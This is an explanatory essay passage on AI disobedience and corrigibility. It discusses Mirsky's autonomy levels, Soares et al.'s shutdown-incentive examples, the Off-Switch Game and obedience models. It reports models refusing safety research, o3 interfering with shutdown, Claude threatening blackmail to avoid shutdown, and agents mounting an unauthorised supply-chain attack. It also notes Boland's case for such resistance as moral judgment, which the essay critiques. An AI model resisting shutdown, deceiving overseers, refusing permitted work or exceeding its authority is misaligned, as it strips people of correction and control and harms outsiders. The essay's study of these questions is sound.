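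Scheutz had raised a different objection with Thomas Arnold and Briggs at the first workshop. They argued that an agent truly disobeys only if its action presupposes some understanding of the command it violates. A robot that stays put because it misheard needs a better microphone, but if it understood the command and refused, people need to know why.

"Some understanding" is open to debate. Unlike a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery, the nonadaptive drone in *R-HTN* represents its task and stops pursuing it. But its directive is only a true-or-false test, and the drone cannot reason about why the zone is dangerous or why the user sent it there.

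Mirsky replies to a related objection, that a machine cannot really disobey because its developers programmed it to act as it does. She answers that the machine is disobeying the user, not the developers, so from the user's side the refusal is genuine. This is a fair answer about where the behaviour comes from, but it doesn't address understanding, since the vacuum cleaner with the flat battery may look just as disobedient to its owner. Mirsky accepts part of the distinction, because she describes machines with no autonomy as capable only of "perceived disobedience". The 2026 call also includes the questions of what separates perceived from true disobedience and whether true disobedience would ever be desirable.

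### Mirsky's levels of disobedience

Mirsky's article appeared in *AI Magazine*, the journal that had published *AI Rebel Agents* seven years earlier. Her subject is intelligent disobedience, departing from a command in order to serve the person who gave it. She draws little on Coman and Aha, citing their article twice in passing, once on the need to think about how much autonomy agents should have and once for examples of machines that only seem to rebel. She uses the five steps instead of their four stages, and replaces their types of rebellion with a scale of autonomy adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles.

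| Level | Example of an agent | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed motions | A faulty motor stops the arm, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1: Support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles | It refuses to go on when a small animal is in its path |
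| 3: Limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches wounds but calls a surgeon if there is trouble | It pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot that supervisors can override | It crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| 5: Full autonomy | A digital agronomist that runs a farm | It switches the farm to a plant outside its original mission |

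A guide dog declines a command (level 2) when it refuses to step into the road, and briefly takes control (level 3) when it pulls its owner away from an obstacle. Mirsky finds level 3 mostly in vehicles, because navigation has clear goals, definite rules and reliable sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health have fewer clear rules, and feedback on a decision may come late or not at all.

Mirsky's scale is inconsistent. At level 1, she leaves it to the user to accept or reject a correction, yet her grammar checker overrules the user. The agronomist at level 5 is a bigger problem. She assumes that every agent above level 0 keeps to its persistent mission, the lasting purpose its makers gave it, but she defines disobedience at level 5 as rejecting that mission. The guide dog's refusal is good because it serves the owner's safety, but nothing comparable justifies the agronomist's disobedience,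 and the agronomist may simply have stopped doing its job.

Mirsky proposes three limits, and the agronomist would break at least one of them. Mirsky argues that research should begin with agents that have a persistent mission and share all their objectives with their human teammates, which means starting with guide robots and leaving areas such as law enforcement until later.

In their game between a leader and a follower, Hornig and Mirsky found that sharing objectives is difficult even for a guide robot. The follower earns nothing for reaching the goal, so it can score well in what they call a safety trap, a set of situations from which no harmless step leads to the goal. For example, if the owner is on a traffic island that nobody can safely leave and the robot blocks ten attempts to step off, the robot earns 10 points while the owner stays on the island. Hornig and Mirsky show that the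 leader can avoid such traps if a safe route to the goal exists at the start, but only if both sides play optimally in a world that does not change.

Another of Mirsky's limits is that designers should clearly define where an agent may act on its own. For example, she says a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions. But earlier in the article she criticises robots that avoid contact too strictly, since a nurse may need to reach into a delivery robot for medicine. A boundary this simple can rule out some of the judgment she wants agents to have.

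Mirsky also wants human designers to keep ultimate control. A surgical robot might act by itself in an emergency, but its developers would set the thresholds for doing so, within the regulations. This leaves the surgeon in the operating room with less control than the absent developers. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit the ability to disobey to make a system override its own safeguards. People already trick language models into giving harmful answers by presenting a request as fiction. She therefore calls for a second layer of guardrails to protect the mechanism for disobedience, but does not say how to build one.

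## Can an AI that may refuse stay under human control?

Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control over machines that can disobey. Researchers in AI safety study this requirement under the name of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct, retrain or shut it down without resistance. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion and set minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

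- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

An agent can decline a task and still meet all the requirements on this list, as long as it is honest and leaves people free to change it or switch it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility more strictly, as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. By that definition, a refusal could itself count against an agent.

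### Declining a task and resisting correction

An agent declines when it does not do what someone told it to do, and resists when it interferes with people's attempts to stop or correct it. The robot that would not walk off the edge was only declining, because the person could still have picked it up, reprogrammed it or turned it off.

The handheld tool that will not release a tile comes closer to resisting human control, because it works against its user's hand. But it only blocks a move in the task and doesn't prevent the user from correcting the tool itself. It would be resisting control if it also tried to stop the user from switching it off.

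An AI that gives a deceptive reason for refusing undermines human control, even when the refusal is right. The repair crew's supervisor relies partly on the scheduling agent's stated reasons when deciding whether to overrule or reprogram it, so a false reason can prevent a correction as effectively as a disabled switch.

The distinction disappears when an agent is ordered to switch itself off, because refusing that order is resisting shutdown. Fortune's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) covers a related case, a study in which chatbots defied orders to delete another model.

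Aha and Coman's 2017 framework does not distinguish declining from resisting, and it never mentions shutdown or correction. They list verbal refusal and a tool's physical resistance as two ways to express rebellion. They assume that the agent will try to explain and negotiate where possible, which suits declining better than resisting. But they also call the ability to "survive and thrive" without always following commands an essential part of AI autonomy. Their examples are agents that cope with surprises and take opportunities, so "survive" need not mean staying on when an operator wants to turn them off, but the framework does not rule out that reading. Coman and Aha also include deceptive justifications in counternarrative intelligence.

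### Why a machine might resist shutdown

A machine can resist human control without having a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues consider agents that maximize a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Such an agent can usually score higher if it keeps running with its present goals. This holds even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it different goals, because it judges any change of goals by the goals it has now.

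Soares and colleagues proved that an obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, creates new problems if the reward is the wrong size. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its work and 4 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. Its expected score is 7. If hiding a fault from them lowers its score for finished work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it has an incentive to hide the fault.

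If the shutdown reward rises to 16, the agent's expected score is 13 when it behaves normally. If it gives up 1 point to alarm the programmers, and this raises the chance of a button press to 90%, its expected score is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.3. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get people to press the button.

With a shutdown reward of exactly 10, neither trick increases the agent's reward. But the agent is then indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to put any effort into repairing a broken one, even though repairing safety measures is one of the requirements.

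Penalties for deception do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty encourages the agent to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception does not cover. They want a system with no such incentive, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their conditions for a shutdown button. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that there had been little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

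### The Off-Switch Game

AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* scheduled a talk on AI rebellion by Coman and her co-authors and a talk on the off switch for the same day, 4 February 2017. The paper behind the second talk, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, looks for conditions under which a robot has a positive reason to keep its off switch working.

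In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what she values. It has one action in mind. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Suppose also that she knows which it is and never makes a mistake.

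| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best to wait because the human's decision gives it information. If she switches it off, the action must have been bad, so not acting serves the robot's own aim better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never gains by disabling its off switch, and that it loses by doing so whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

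People do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This falls below 0 when e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Since acting at once is still worth −2, the robot then switches itself off, which makes it useless but harmless.

A robot is more dangerous when it is more confident. If it gives the action a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate. It now bypasses the human if she makes mistakes more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%. If it is certain that the action is good, it bypasses her if there is any chance that she will make a mistake.

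An AI is sometimes right to bypass a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

The flat error rate in this example is a simplification. In the original model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, she would block the good action in the first example 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over its next best choice is

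Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decisions better reflect what is good for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot with too little confidence chooses badly among its options, and the loss grows with the number of options. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. A robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

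The human's veto in this game is compatible with a rebel agent's veto over what people tell it to do. An action would go ahead only if both sides accepted it, and either could prevent it without disabling the other. This works well as long as doing nothing is safe, but a surgical robot that stops in the middle of an operation could harm the patient.

### When the robot doubts the order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied ordinary orders instead of an off switch. At each step of their model, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot aims to satisfy the person's preferences, but only she knows what they are, and she sometimes gives the wrong order.

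The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a robot that fetches coffee, the features might be price, speed and taste, and the weights would show how much the person cares about each. The robot estimates the weights from her past and present orders, then chooses the action that scores highest. It assumes that better orders are more likely:

P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a ÷ β)

A small β means she nearly always gives the best order, and a very large β means her orders are close to random.

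Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that always obeys. They defined obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value it gains, on average, over following every order. They proved that a robot that makes the best use of the orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that blind obedience is best only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the person was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain more over always obeying, but it took longer to learn.

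These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. When the model lacked some of the features she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the coffee robot's model has no feature for allergies. If she orders a slow, expensive drink made with oat milk, the robot may treat the order as a mistake and bring one with cow's milk. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

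In the extreme case, no set of weights in the robot's model makes the order the best choice, so the robot disobeys from the first order. A robot would ignore every order to stop, for example, if its model had no feature on which stopping scores better than working. That is a good reason to make obedience to a stop command independent of the robot's guesses about what people really want.

The robot can partly check its own model. Milli and colleagues recommend that it choose the weights that make the person's orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A robot using this method acts the same even if it misjudges how erratic the person is. If it has the right features, it should also nearly always find weights that explain a single order. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey the first ten orders while it calculated how often it would have followed an order if that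 order were its only evidence. If the rate was well below 100%, the robot concluded that it was probably missing features and kept obeying. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now. Neither their model nor the Off-Switch Game can settle the ethical cases, though, because both define what is good by the person's preferences. If Cara's supervisor wanted to release a product with a lethal flaw, a robot that understood his preferences perfectly would help him do it.

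### The case for deference first

People who put deference first can point out that a machine's mistakes are much worse if nobody can correct them. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives several reasons why developers may need to change a system's goals. They may have specified the goal badly, as when an AI that aims for users' approval starts flattering them. The AI may have learned the wrong lesson from its training examples. Or the developers' preferences may change, perhaps because the AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. In that last case the AI has done nothing wrong, and its confidence in its old goals would be no reason to keep them.

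Deference also requires less agreement about ethics. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than the full range of human values. People who disagree about euthanasia or animal rights can still agree that a machine should remain open to correction.

The drawback of a deferential machine is that it passes on the faults of whoever controls it. An engineering agent that did everything its supervisor asked would help release a product with a lethal flaw if told to. But this supports only a right to refuse the work, and the agent can do that without stopping anyone from switching it off.

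### Refusal without resistance

This middle position keeps most of the appeal of Cara's refusals. The engineer who refuses to continue does not take control away from her supervisor, who can assign somebody else. The company loses some time if she is wrong, but if she is right, her supervisor has been warned and at least one person has not contributed to the harm.

AI developers have written similar rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and decline a task it finds sufficiently unethical, even one from Anthropic. Claude may object openly, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, require a model to refuse some requests but forbid it to adopt aims of its own, such as self-preservation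 or evading shutdown.

Some evidence suggests that models can refuse work without sabotaging it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had four models act as coding assistants at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research.

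Those refusals were open, so the researchers could respond to them. Such refusals could still do damage if a laboratory depended on AI for its safety work, because people would then need the models' help to find out what was wrong with the models. The more people rely on an agent, the harder it is to overrule its refusal by giving the task to somebody else.

Resistance can also be hard to see. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then returns to its own. Such an agent would not have to refuse anything before then, so its programmers might discover the conflicting goal too late to correct it.

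### Disobedience as moral judgment

Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, goes further and argues that some apparent disobedience is early evidence of ethical reasoning. His best argument compares AI agents to professionals. A doctor may face a hospital policy that conflicts with a patient's welfare, and soldiers learn to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. The Nuremberg trials rejected obedience to orders as an excuse when a moral choice was possible. People don't consider such professionals safe merely because they obey, so Boland wants developers to train and test AI agents for ethical judgment and to allow an "ethical override" in extreme cases. He suggests starting with medical triage and disaster response, where every option may involve some harm and there may be no time to ask for guidance.

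Boland applies this view to two tests from 2025. In the first, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. In the second, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. When Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, it threatened to reveal the affair. In its written reasoning, Claude noted that accepting the shutdown would respect the company's chain of authority but fail its mission and harm American interests. Boland interprets this as a system weighing an order against what it took to be a higher obligation.

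Boland is right that the testers had assigned the goals, and that a vague mission with unclear benefits makes a poor moral dilemma. But the maths test contains no moral dilemma, since nobody suffers if a problem goes unsolved. Boland himself accepts an explanation that doesn't involve ethics: training rewards models for completing tasks, and so may teach them to get around obstacles. The professions are a good model for refusing to take part, but a poor one for resisting shutdown. The blackmail isn't professional conduct either, since a soldier's right to refuse an unlawful order doesn't entitle him to blackmail his commander.

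A 2026 incident raises a further difficulty for Boland's view. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability that the UK institute ran in July, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. During the test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published that October, examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

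These agents did things nobody had authorised, and they acted against outsiders. An agent that exceeds its instructions is therefore not necessarily exercising moral judgment. An agent that refused harmful steps on safety grounds, as Aha and Coman recommend, would not have made the attack. To distinguish this kind of refusal from exceeding instructions, Boland's tests would need to cover what an agent does during a task as well as how well it reasons about ethics when asked.
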